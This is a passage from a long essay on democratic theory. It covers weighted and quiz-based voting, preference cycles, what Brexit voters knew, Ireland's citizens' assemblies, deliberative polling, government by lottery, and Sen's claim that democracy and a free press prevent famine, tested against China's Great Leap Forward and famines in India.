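In later work, including *Debating Democracy*, written with Landemore, Brennan favours a method that takes nobody's vote away. Everyone states a preference, answers a short quiz on basic political facts, and reports characteristics such as income, age, sex and race. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would have chosen if everyone had got a perfect score, the same method political scientists use to estimate "enlightened preferences". The government publishes the anonymous data so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

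This deals with much of the worry that informed voters are richer or whiter than everyone else, since each group keeps its share of the population. It can't correct for characteristics that nobody records, so Estlund's hidden biases remain. The choice of characteristics can also decide the result. In the earlier example of a town voting on a property tax, the estimate of 580 supporters among 1,000 informed people treated tenants and homeowners separately. If the statisticians ignored housing, they would extend the even split among the 300 well-informed people to the whole town and announce a tie. Publishing the data would let others find arithmetical mistakes, but it wouldn't settle which model to use. Voters on the losing side might also find it hard to accept the result of a regression over a count of the ballots.

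In the model in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026), the voters write the test themselves. They all write multiple-choice questions about the issue and review one another's questions for relevance, clarity, bias and accuracy. Each person then answers questions that he or she neither wrote nor reviewed, and the score determines the weight of that person's vote on that issue only, so a good score on flood defences would bring no extra influence over schools.

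Manfredi proves that if competence varies and weights rise with it, the correct side's expected lead is larger than under equal voting with the same average weight. The gain per voter equals the covariance between voters' weights and 2p − 1, where *p* is a voter's competence. Suppose 50 of 100 voters are right 45% of the time and the other 50 are right 65% of the time. With equal votes, the correct side's expected lead is 10 votes, and it wins about 85% of the time. If the first group gets 0.5 votes each and the second gets 1.5, the expected lead doubles to 20, and the correct side wins about 97% of the time.

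Unequal weights can increase the expected lead without making the result more accurate, because they also increase random variation. Manfredi's calculations for groups of 501 people with ten-question tests suggest that the larger lead usually outweighs the added variation, especially when average competence is close to one half. But the calculations assume that voters err independently and that test scores reflect competence on the decision itself. If the test in the example favoured the wrong half, the expected lead would fall to zero and the vote would be no more accurate than a coin toss.

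The scoring rule can also give a negative weight to someone who does much better than chance. To discourage guessing, it deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer on a four-option question. Someone who gets six of ten such questions right then scores 4.67, or 0.47 per question. In the log-odds version of the model, any score below 0.5 produces a negative weight, so this person's vote would count against the option they chose, even though random guessing would have produced only two or three right answers. Manfredi suggests other formulas that avoid negative weights, and leaves open how people might manipulate the questions, reviews and answers.

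The calibration that Hannon recommended in 2025 for judging democracies could help here too. Researchers could ask people to take such a test and then vote on questions whose answers later become known, such as forecasts, to see whether weighted votes do better than equal ones. If they do, that would support using the weights for similar forecasts. It would be much weaker evidence about the factory safety law, where the people who do best on the test may also have the most to lose.

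## The Brexit vote and Ireland's citizens' assemblies: populist and enlightened democracy

A country that doesn't trust diplomas or quizzes to identify its better voters can keep votes equal and try to improve voters' opinions. Supporters of enlightened democracy want it to do this before a vote decides an issue, while populists distrust anything that delays what the majority wants now.

The populist idea owes much to the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he held that a people has a general will, which aims at the common good, and that only laws expressing it are legitimate. He distinguished it from the "will of all", the sum of what people want for themselves. Citizens who vote on a law should ask whether it fits the general will, and those who lose learn that they were mistaken about it. Taken alone, this seems to put the majority beyond criticism,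 but Rousseau also thought that the people always want what is good for them but don't always see what it is, and he wanted them to be well informed when they voted.

James Madison, one of the main drafters of the American constitution, hoped that representatives would make the correction. In *The Federalist* No. 10 (1787), he wrote that passing public views through an elected body could "refine and enlarge" them, because its members might see the country's true interest better than the people would if they met to decide for themselves. He admitted that schemers could instead win elections and then betray the voters.

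Riker defined populism more sharply in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, populists believe that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. Liberals, in Riker's sense, treat no vote as sacred, and value elections because they let people get rid of their rulers. Riker objected to populism on the grounds that even if every voter has clear and well-informed preferences, there may be nothing that the people as a whole want.

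### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three people have to choose between a storm barrier, higher dykes and moving the villages inland:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherman | Barrier | Dykes | Moving |
| Farmer | Dykes | Moving | Barrier |
| Nurse | Moving | Barrier | Dykes |

Two of them prefer the barrier to dykes, two prefer dykes to moving, and two prefer moving to the barrier. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so whatever it chooses, a majority would prefer something else. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

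Even without a circle, the voting method can decide the result. Suppose four voters rank the options barrier, dykes, moving; three rank them moving, dykes, barrier; and two rank them dykes, moving, barrier. If the option with the most first choices wins, the barrier wins with four. If the top two go to a run-off, moving beats the barrier by five to four. But dykes, which had the fewest first choices, would beat both in one-to-one votes, the barrier by five to four and moving by six to three. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) treats circles and results that depend on the method as core parts of the research that Riker inspired.

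The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied that circles are rare in practice. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), he re-examined the historical cases in which Riker claimed to have found one and argued that the evidence did not support Riker. Even if voters ranked three options at random, a circle would arise only 5.6% of the time with three voters and about 8.8% of the time with a very large electorate. Real preferences are usually more orderly. If people place the three options on a single scale, such as cost, and like each option less the further it is from their favourite, no circle can arise, because a circle requires every option to be somebody's last choice and nobody ranks the middle one last.

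It's hard to say exactly how rare circles are, because most ballots don't record full rankings and circles become more likely as the number of options grows. Still, Mackie convincingly answers the claim that popular choices are usually meaningless. His reply is less helpful for deciding which options go on the ballot and how to describe them.

### What the British ballot left open

On 23 June 2016, the United Kingdom voted by 51.9% to 48.1% to leave the European Union rather than remain in it. Remaining meant roughly keeping the existing arrangement, but leaving could mean anything from staying in the EU's single market, as non-member Norway does, to trading with no agreement. The ballot did not mention the single market, the customs union or the border between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland.

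A majority can want to leave the EU even if no particular way of leaving has majority support. Suppose that of 100 voters, 48 want to remain, 26 want to leave but keep close ties, and 26 want to leave and cut those ties. Leave beats Remain by 52 to 48. But if three of the voters who want close ties would rather remain than cut them, and three of those who want to cut ties would rather remain than leave and still follow many EU rules, Remain would beat either version of leaving by 51 to 49. Leave won the first vote because it combined two proposals that different people wanted, not because majority preferences ran in a circle.

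Nobody knows whether British voters were divided in this way, but Parliament had a similar problem. On 27 March 2019, the prime minister, Theresa May, told the House of Commons that she was working to deliver "the will of the people". The same day, MPs voted on eight options and rejected all of them. A second referendum could have put the actual terms to voters, which the first had not done. But most people calling for one wanted to remain, so many Leave voters understandably saw it as an attempt to cancel the first.

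### What British voters knew

Shortly before the referendum, the polling company Ipsos MORI found that people on average thought citizens of other EU countries made up 15% of the UK population, when the true figure was about 5%. Leave supporters guessed about 20% and Remain supporters about 10%. Nearly half the public also believed the Leave campaign's claim that the UK sent the EU £350 million a week. The claim ignored the UK's rebate, which reduced the payment to about £250 million. On the Remain side, the Treasury wrongly forecast that a vote to leave would cause an immediate recession.

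Leave voters did not necessarily know less than Remain voters. Carl, Richards and Heath, in *Leave and Remain voters' knowledge of the EU after the referendum*, gave a large national sample a quiz with nine neutral questions and six whose answers suited one side or the other. The two groups did equally well on average, with or without adjustment for their backgrounds. What UK Thinks' *Are Leave Voters Less Knowledgeable About The EU Than Remain Voters?* (2018) adds that this doesn't mean either group was well informed, or that false claims made no difference. It also cites another study, in which Leave voters were less accurate on most, but not all, of the subjects covered. The results seem to depend partly on which questions are asked.

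*As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023) estimates how a better-informed electorate would have voted in the Brexit referendum. It applies the method for estimating informed opinion to a 2017 survey of 2,067 people, which included six questions on general political knowledge. About a quarter of the sample got all six right. The model predicts that if everyone had done so, Remain would have won easily, with support for leaving at 41.3%, or 42.2% after accounting for party loyalty. Studies of ordinary elections have usually found much smaller effects, of about two to five percentage points.

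Like other estimates made with this method, this one may not isolate the effect of knowledge. People who trust established institutions may be more likely both to follow politics and to vote Remain, and learning the answers to six questions would not necessarily make anyone more trusting. The EU quiz result also casts doubt on the estimate. If Leave and Remain voters from similar backgrounds knew the same amount about the EU, a model based on that knowledge would probably have found a much smaller effect.

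Some more direct evidence that information changed votes comes from a leaflet arguing for remaining, which the government sent to every household before the campaign. Pickard (2019) estimates that exposure to the leaflet reduced a person's probability of voting Leave by three percentage points, by changing beliefs about disputed subjects. The effect was larger among people who saw few other sources. But the leaflet was written to persuade, so we can't tell what balanced information would have done.

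Many Leave voters would say this misses the point because they were expressing a value. In Lord Ashcroft's large referendum-day poll, 49% of Leave voters said their main reason was the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK. Someone can hold this view while fully understanding its consequences, just as a person may prefer running a small shop to a better-paid job in a large one. A low quiz score doesn't make that preference wrong. Remain voters who felt European were also expressing a value.

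However, even people who vote on principle usually rely on some facts. To judge how much control Britain would regain, voters needed to know which decisions the EU was making and how much freedom a new trade agreement would leave. *Why Britain Voted for Brexit* finds that judgements about immigration and the economic costs and benefits strongly influenced votes, along with voters' emotions and their opinions of the leaders. National identity influenced votes indirectly, by shaping people's attitudes. The result combines all these influences, so it can't show how many people would have voted differently if they had known more.

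### How Ireland prepared two referendums

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so its voters also have the last word. But before several recent votes, a smaller group made up mostly or entirely of randomly chosen citizens studied the question.

The first of these groups was a convention with 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chairman. A polling company drew the citizens from the electoral register to roughly match the population in sex, age, region and social class. In April 2013 they spent a weekend on same-sex marriage. According to the report of the Convention on the Constitution (2013), members first heard from lawyers and a specialist in family therapy, then from three groups in favour and three against, including the Catholic bishops. They discussed the matter at small tables, heard what other tables had said and went through the draft ballot paper before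 they voted. Seventy-nine supported same-sex marriage, 19 opposed it and one had no opinion. In the referendum of May 2015, 62% of voters supported same-sex marriage.

To consider abortion, the government set up a Citizens' Assembly with no politicians among its 99 members. Since 1983, Article 40.3.3 of the constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out almost all abortions. The assembly, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, discussed abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. Laffoy told a committee of the Irish parliament that members heard 25 experts, 17 campaigning and other groups, and recordings of six women affected by the law (Oireachtas, 2017). The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions. Members could ask for further information, and Laffoy added the fifth weekend so that they would not have to rush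 the vote.

In the first ballot, 87% voted against keeping the article as it was. In the second, 56% preferred to replace or amend it rather than delete it. In the third, 57% voted to let parliament decide the law. Members then voted on what that law should say, and 64% recommended allowing abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. In May 2018, after the government had published a plan to allow abortion on request up to twelve weeks, 66% of voters agreed to let parliament legislate.

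Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match between 64% of the assembly and 66% of the public a striking correlation. It looks less striking because the two groups answered different questions. The assembly also had only 99 members, so chance in selecting them could easily have moved any of its results by up to ten points. A different 99 people might have rejected the option that won with 56%.

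It is also unclear whether the assembly changed many minds about reforming the law. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports a poll in which only 16% of the public wanted to keep the article as it stood, close to the 13% in the assembly. The assembly's main contribution was probably a detailed proposal. A parliamentary committee broadly endorsed it, and the government told voters what law it would introduce if they voted yes. Irish voters knew fairly well what would follow from either result, unlike British voters in 2016.

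### The defeats of March 2024

In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that had also begun in a citizens' assembly. The first would have extended the constitution's protection of families based on marriage to those based on "other durable relationships". The second would have replaced a 1937 clause about women's "duties in the home" with one about care. According to Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality*, 67.7% voted against the first and 73.9% against the second, on a turnout of 44.4%. Democracy International notes that most predictions were for a Yes in both votes.

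*Women and the Constitutional Politics of Care in Ireland* (Dobbs, 2024) traces how the wording on care changed. Under the old clause, the state would "endeavour" to spare mothers from having to work outside the home. The assembly wanted a clause obliging the state to give carers reasonable support at home and in the community. The parliamentary committee kept this obligation in its proposed text. Under the government's version, the state would only "strive" to support care, and only care that family members gave one another. Some departments had feared that judges would end up deciding how much the state had to spend. The prime minister, Leo Varadkar, said he was not sure that the assembly's wording was stronger than the government's (The Irish Times, *Leo Varadkar unsure Citizens’ Assembly wording on carers stronger than proposed amendment*, 2024).

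Some voters who would have liked the assembly's proposal opposed the weaker one. Disability campaigners, for example, objected that it still treated care as the family's job. Other voters did not know what either amendment would do. The government had published no plan for carers and had not explained which relationships counted as durable. JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024) notes that the wording on durable relationships also departed from the committee's advice.

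The care vote is therefore weak evidence that voters disagreed with the assembly, because they weren't voting on what it had recommended. But two thirds of voters also rejected the family amendment, which did follow the assembly's general aim of recognising more kinds of family. The assembly had made 45 recommendations on subjects from politics to domestic violence, so it had much less time for each than its predecessor had for abortion. Unclear wording may explain both defeats, but if we blame the wording whenever voters reject an assembly's idea, no referendum can count as evidence against assemblies.

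### What happens when people deliberate

We can't tell from the Irish votes what members would have thought without the discussions. For that, we need to compare people who deliberate with similar people who don't. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll for this purpose. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring the participants together to discuss the issues, and survey them again. Participants fill in the questionnaires privately and don't have to reach an agreement.

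Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on one called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals. They read arguments for and against each one, talked in groups of about 13 with a moderator, and put questions to experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part. On 26 of the proposals, Republicans and Democrats had started far apart. These are some of the largest changes in support:

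| Proposal | Party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The control group hardly changed. Participants also learned more about the issues, and each party's supporters felt noticeably warmer towards the other party. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the effect of information separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all, so the discussion seems to matter.

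Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later and found that participants had moved much of the way back to their old views. Compared with the control group, the lasting effect on policy opinions was close to zero. Yet just before the 2020 presidential election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with about four in the control group. They were also following the campaign more closely and more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

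Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged in politics, which later affected how they voted. This is possible, but such a large difference in votes is surprising when the changes in policy opinions had mostly faded. People willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may also differ from people who only answer surveys, although the two groups initially had similar political knowledge on most of the questions. The changes measured right after the weekend are stronger evidence than the effect on the election.

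Researchers could check whether discussion brought people closer to the truth in the Eiffel Tower tests because they knew the correct answer, but nobody knows the right number of refugees to admit. America in One Room shows that people revise their opinions when they hear the other side. To conclude that their new opinions are better, we have to trust the process that produced them.

### Steering and polarisation

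Organisers can influence that process without telling anybody what to think, because they write the briefing, choose the speakers and draft the ballot. Anti-abortion groups complained of such influence in the Irish assembly, and SPUC's *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland* draws attention to two speakers, one from a British abortion provider and one from an American institute that studies reproductive health. Laffoy answered that she had chosen speakers for their expertise and impartiality, that members heard both sides of the ethical argument, and that all the papers were public.

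In America in One Room, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. That is reassuring about the moderators, but participants can't notice an argument that nobody has told them about. Since everyone reads the same briefing, an omission in it produces a shared error. The American organisers let opponents check the material, which helps. A better test would be to hold two assemblies on the same question, with separate organisers and briefings, and see whether they agree. It would also help if outsiders did more of the evaluations. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* observes that Fishkin both invented the deliberative poll and largely runs it.

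Another worry is that discussion makes groups more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people who mostly agree hear more arguments for their own side, and also try to keep up with the opinions of those around them. Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people at random, supplying arguments for both sides and keeping the final answers private. This seems to have worked in Dallas, where the people who had started at the two ends of the scale moved closer together on all 26 divisive proposals. A little of this would have happened anyway, because somebody at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, but these participants moved closer together than the equivalent people in the control group did. Because the groups were carefully mixed, we can learn very little from this result about political discussion among friends or online.

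A more basic difficulty is that almost nobody takes part. When the 99 members of an assembly change their minds, millions of voters still have their old opinions. Those voters can follow the assembly's advice, which is sensible if they have reason to trust it, but then they are following an opinion leader and will share its mistakes. Fishkin and colleagues argue that an assembly is useful even if its members later return to their old views, because it shows what the public would think with the arguments fresh in mind. That is a good reason to listen to the assembly, but a weaker reason to impose its result on people who have never heard the arguments, since they may soon vote to reverse it.

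### Whether "enlightened" means agreeing with elites

Critics of enlightened democracy suspect its advocates of calling the public enlightened when it agrees with educated people. The examples seem to support this suspicion, since the estimate of an informed Brexit vote favoured Remain, which most graduates supported, and the Irish assemblies favoured reforms that most of the political establishment came to support. In *Fears of ‘majoritarian tyrannies’ are not antidemocratic but antipopulist*, Schedler acknowledges that elites have often used warnings about the majority to defend their own privileges. But he argues that the same warnings let a mistreated minority demand reasons from the majority, which helps citizens hold one another to account.

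The definition of enlightened democracy partly answers the accusation, because it concerns how people decide, whatever the result. A vote to leave the EU after a fair and thorough discussion would be enlightened, and a thoughtless vote to remain would not. Some of the evidence also fits the accusation poorly. Deliberation in Dallas turned many Democrats against expensive programmes that their own politicians were proposing. In Ireland, ministers and officials weakened the assembly's demand for a duty to support carers.

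The modelled referendum is more open to the charge, because it compares people's real votes with votes they never cast. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen reply that richer people tend to be better informed, so taking every vote at face value favours those who already know how to get what they want. They offer their estimate as a warning to politicians who are too sure what the people want, not as a replacement for the count. That seems a reasonable use. A government that replaced the count with such an estimate would confirm what populists say about elites. The Leiden Law Blog's *A Tale of Two Democracies* describes a cycle that can develop, in which elites who distrust the public take more decisions away from it, and the resentment this causes strengthens the movements they fear.

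### Landemore's case for choosing by lot

Landemore, who earlier defended large and varied groups, now argues in *Politics Without Politicians* (2026) that citizens chosen by lot should govern instead of elected politicians. In her view, elections favour the confident and well connected, and the winners respond most to the rich. A lottery would also bring in shy people who would never run for office. The state would pay members and cover childcare and travel, and experts would answer members' questions but not make the decisions.

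She draws on her work with assemblies in France, including one in which about 185 randomly chosen citizens considered the law on assisted dying. In *Policy by the People*, a review of the book, Porter finds her account inspiring but points out that these assemblies only advised. Members of an earlier French assembly on climate change made more than a hundred recommendations and were very dissatisfied in the end, because they felt that politicians had taken control away from them. No such assembly has yet had the final say on a major national question and clearly succeeded, so the evidence for using them as advisers is much stronger than the evidence for replacing parliaments with them.

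Porter also doubts that a lottery would get rid of political leaders. One member of the climate assembly, whom Landemore calls Omar, shouted at experts and was hard to get on with, but the other members liked and respected him. Porter sees him as a budding politician. If people like him came to dominate an assembly, its quieter members might start to let them decide, much as voters now let politicians decide.

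A lottery would also take away voters' power to dismiss representatives at the next election. Members would leave when their term ended, but voters could not punish them for a bad decision, so members would have less reason to fear voters. Somebody would also have to run the draw, choose the experts and make sure that each assembly disbanded on time. Riker's modest argument for elections, that they let people get rid of their rulers, would apply to whoever held those jobs.

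## Famine in China and its absence in India: elections and a free press as warnings

Removing bad rulers requires much less of voters than choosing good policies. Famine is the best-known test of whether the power to remove rulers is enough to protect people. The Indian economist Amartya Sen noticed that governments seem to prevent famines wherever voters can dismiss them and newspapers can criticise them. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he claims that no independent and democratic country with a relatively free press has ever suffered a substantial famine.

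Sen's claim is about substantial famines in independent countries, so it doesn't cover small famines or famines in colonies such as Bengal, where millions starved under British rule in 1943. He also claims only that democracy is enough to prevent famine, not that it is necessary, so a dictatorship without famines is not a counterexample.

Two mechanisms, information and motive, could explain the pattern. Rulers have to learn that people are starving while there is still time to help, and journalists and opposition politicians have good reasons to publicize it. Rulers almost never go hungry themselves, but a minister who expects an election has something to lose if voters starve. Both information and motive are needed, because a ruler who knows about a famine and doesn't care will let it continue, and one who cares but believes the granaries are full may export the grain.

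Sen thinks famines are easy to prevent once a government tries. The victims are usually the very poor, who can't afford food even when there is some to buy. If the government pays them to build roads or dig wells, they can buy grain, and traders have a reason to bring it.

### How China lost sight of its harvest

China's Communist Party claimed a scientific understanding of how societies develop, and by the late 1950s its planners controlled the growing, sale and eating of grain in almost every village. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise fast enough to overtake Britain within fifteen years. The party moved peasants into huge communes, and about 41 million workers left farming within a year.

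*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how the planners lost track of the harvest. Officials competed to please Mao by reporting record yields. In June 1958, a commune in Henan province claimed about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare, which would be exceptional even today. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, whereas Chinese farmers now get about seven.

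All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures exaggerated their harvest that year, by between 13% and 308%. Adding up more reports could not correct an error they all shared. The leaders knew there was some exaggeration and tried to allow for it. In November, the vice-premier responsible for agriculture estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes after making deductions, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real figure was about 200 million.

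Mao and his colleagues began to worry about having too much grain, and the area sown with it fell by about 10% in 1959. The harvest fell by 15%, but the state took more grain than the year before and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes.

*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) explains that the state claimed 80% to 90% of each area's surplus, so an inflated harvest report raised the quota. Suppose a county harvests 1,000 tonnes and needs 800 for itself. If the state takes 85% of the true surplus of 200 tonnes, the county keeps 830. If officials report a harvest of 1,500 tonnes, the surplus appears to be 700 and the state takes 595. That leaves 405 tonnes, about half of what the county needs. When officials could not find the grain they had reported, they accused peasants of hiding it and searched their homes.

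Beijing had almost no other way to find out. The government had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers were celebrating the records. Local officials controlled the statistics offices and staged what visiting leaders saw. Even refugees could not easily spread the news, because militiamen stopped most people who tried to flee to the cities, as the London Review of Books' *Tombstone* recounts.

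One senior leader, the defence minister Peng Dehuai, did speak up. At a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959, he wrote Mao a letter criticising the Leap's excesses and the false reports, though he did not mention famine. Li Rui, then one of Mao's secretaries, recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that he had expected the party to correct its policies. In *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, Mao (1959) scolded comrades who wanted to hear "only good things" and advised them to listen to criticism. But Peng and his supporters soon lost their posts. Officials across the country saw what had happened to him and went on reporting good harvests.

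### Ambition, fear and fixed quotas

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, studied why officials took so much grain by comparing provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members. Alternates had more to gain because full membership brought much greater power and privileges, while full members had little chance of rising further. Kung and Chen reported that excess procurement was about 3% higher under alternates, which was associated with about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They attributed nearly 17% of the excess death rate to political rank.

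The *American Political Science Review*'s *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article these figures come from may contain errors that make its main findings unreliable, and that the original data are no longer available. A later article, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), compared leaders just above and just below the line between the two ranks and found a gap in procurement three times as large as the average one. This design is better, but Kung also co-wrote the earlier article, so the result is not independent confirmation.

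He and Wu studied the effect of fear instead of ambition. In 1957 and 1958, the party had branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them officials who had criticised it at Mao's invitation. Across about 1,400 counties, those with heavier purges later exaggerated their yields more, gave up more grain and suffered more deaths. Because these counties may have differed in other ways, He and Wu also used the date the Communists captured each county during the civil war, which affected how many people they later purged. The finding is plausible, though the date of capture could have affected the famine in other ways.

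Lies were only part of the problem. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculated how much food the countryside kept after the state took its share. The 1959 harvest left rural people with an average of about 2,330 calories a day. Heavy work and healthy growth required 1,871, and bare survival required 804 by their estimate. The 804 figure seems very low, but the average was well above even the higher standard, so some areas must have had much less food than others.

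Meng and colleagues found that, across 19 provinces, death rates were higher where people produced more grain per head, but only in the famine years. Officials had falsified the harvest figures, so the researchers estimated production from weather, land and other data that nobody was likely to have manipulated. They also checked the pattern across counties by counting how many people born around the famine were still alive in 1990.

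They argue this happened because the state fixed quotas in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive areas. Suppose it expects 300 kilograms of grain per person in one region and 220 in another, and wants to leave each with 200. It sets quotas of 100 and 20. If both harvests then fall short by a fifth, the regions produce 240 and 176 kilograms. After the quotas they have 140 and 156, so people in the more productive region have less to eat. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32% to 43% of the deaths, though they call the calculation rough.

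In *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), Ó Gráda is more cautious about how much food there was. If the official harvest figures refer to unhusked grain or still contain exaggerations, the planners had a much smaller margin for error. He also finds that the famine was worst in the poorest regions, which seems to contradict Meng and colleagues. Both findings may be right, since a region can grow a lot of grain per head and still be poor.

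### How many died, and what Mao knew

Estimates of the famine's death toll run from 16.5 million to 45 million. Researchers subtract the deaths they would expect in normal years from the total, so the result depends heavily on the normal death rate they assume. In a population of about 650 million, lowering that rate by one per thousand adds some 650,000 famine deaths a year. Specialist demographers had estimated between 18 and 32.5 million deaths. The historian Frank Dikötter got 45 million by adding roughly half to the highest of their estimates. Ó Gráda objects that this assumes an implausibly low normal death rate of 10 per thousand, and I trust the demographers' range more.

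In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter also argues that Mao received many reports of the horror and still demanded more grain. In March 1959, for instance, Mao told officials at a secret meeting to take up to a third of the harvest. If so, Mao failed to stop the famine mainly because he lacked the motive to.

Fan and colleagues think Mao and the central government mostly didn't know about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial leaders decided how much of the procured grain to sell back to villages. In 1959, provincial leaders were already selling more grain back where the famine was worst. Beijing did not start taking less grain from the worst-hit provinces until 1961, although it had helped provinces hit by floods in 1954 and 1956.

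This shows that the two levels of government behaved differently, but a government that knew about the famine and cared more about cities and exports could have behaved the same way. Helping after a flood was also easier for Mao, because it didn't require him to admit that his own policy had failed. When a few local officials did warn Beijing of shortages in 1959, it told them to find a solution themselves, and months later accepted their assurances that they had.

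Mao learned in October 1960 that about a million people had died in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan. He then asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw, apparently because he didn't trust his colleagues to tell him. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, grasped how bad things were only after a long visit to his home province in 1961. China then imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain in a year, and the famine ended. Fan and colleagues estimate that more than 14 million people had died in 1959 and 1960, while the state still held millions of tonnes of grain in its granaries.

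Peasants knew less than the planners about national accounts, but they knew when their village was starving and had no safe way to report it. The planners either did not know or could ignore it. Mao had punished the people who might have corrected him, so if he was unaware of the famine, he was largely to blame for that.

### India before and after independence

Sen supports his claim with two comparisons, which ThePrint sets out: India before and after independence, and democratic India and Communist China.

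The Bengal famine of 1943, which Sen witnessed as a child, killed up to 3 million people, according to Biofortified's *Amartya Sen's entitlement thesis muddied by history of China's great famine* (2010). In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen argued that the famine happened mainly because wartime spending had pushed the price of rice far beyond what labourers and fishermen could pay, not because the food supply had collapsed. The provincial government never officially declared a famine, which would have obliged it to organise relief, and censorship restricted the news until a Calcutta newspaper, *The Statesman*, printed photographs of the dying that August. Britain had a parliament and a lively press, but Bengalis could not vote in British elections. Bengal had elected ministers, but only a minority of adults could vote for them, and the British governor could overrule their decisions.

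India has had no famine on that scale since 1947. Large famines had already become rarer before democracy, so their disappearance was less sudden than Sen says. After a terrible series in the late nineteenth century, India had few between about 1908 and 1943, partly because of railways and relief rules. Bengal's government failed to apply those rules in 1943, but independent India inherited them along with the railways.

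The drought in Bihar in 1966–67 was the first severe test. The state government was reluctant to speak of famine before the elections of February 1967, in which the ruling Congress party lost its majority. The coalition that replaced it declared a famine in April and expanded relief. Elections therefore gave one government a reason to play the crisis down and the next a reason to act. Deaths seem to have been far fewer than in Bengal, but the United States had also sent India about a fifth of the American wheat crop in 1966. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) uses Bihar to challenge Sen, and notes that Sen's argument depends partly on assumptions about what motivates people.

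Maharashtra in 1972–73 is a better example for Sen. After several years of drought, the state employed nearly five million people on relief works at the peak, and their wages let them buy grain. Opposition parties and marches by hungry labourers kept pressure on the government. Still, the development researcher Stephen Devereux lists the drought among the famines of the twentieth century, with about 130,000 deaths. If that is right, whether Maharashtra counts against Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine "substantial".

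The comparison with China is also complicated, because China may have been the poorer country. Sen says China was in many ways doing better economically than India, but one set of figures that Ó Gráda cites puts China's income per head in 1957 at $568, the lowest of 69 countries, and India's at $876. China also had a long history of famines, and Ó Gráda thinks the Great Leap Forward would have killed far fewer people in a country twice as rich.

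However, poverty can't explain why China exported grain while its people starved. An elected Indian government would probably not have survived trying to force the whole countryside into communes, so democracy may have protected Indians from the policy as well as from its results. China is still not a democracy, but it has had no famine since 1962. Its government cut the share of the grain harvest it took from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. Dictatorships can learn from a catastrophe, but China's did so only after millions of people had died.

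### Cases that look like exceptions

People began to starve in Malawi in early 2002, although the country had held multiparty elections since 1994. The government had sold its emergency maize reserve, and both it and foreign donors relied on crop estimates that were much too high. Churches, charities and newspapers raised the alarm months before the president declared a disaster. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to about 3,000. An unknown number of people died in Niger's food crisis in 2005. The recently re-elected president, Mamadou Tandja, insisted that his people looked well fed while aid workers were treating thousands of starving children.

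Information got out in both countries, but the governments were slow to act on it. Olivier Rubin's *Democracy and Famine* treats both cases as famines in democracies. Defenders of Sen can reply that the democracies were weak and the death tolls small compared with China's or Bengal's. That is fair, but it replaces the claim that famine never happens in a democracy with one about how severe it gets.

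Sen's claim could also become true by definition. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argues that Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe counted as a democracy in the sense Sen's theory needs, since its harassed newspapers would still have reported a famine. Most people would disagree, given how Mugabe treated his opponents. But we should judge whether a country is a democracy by its elections and press. If we call it undemocratic because it had a famine, no famine could count against Sen.

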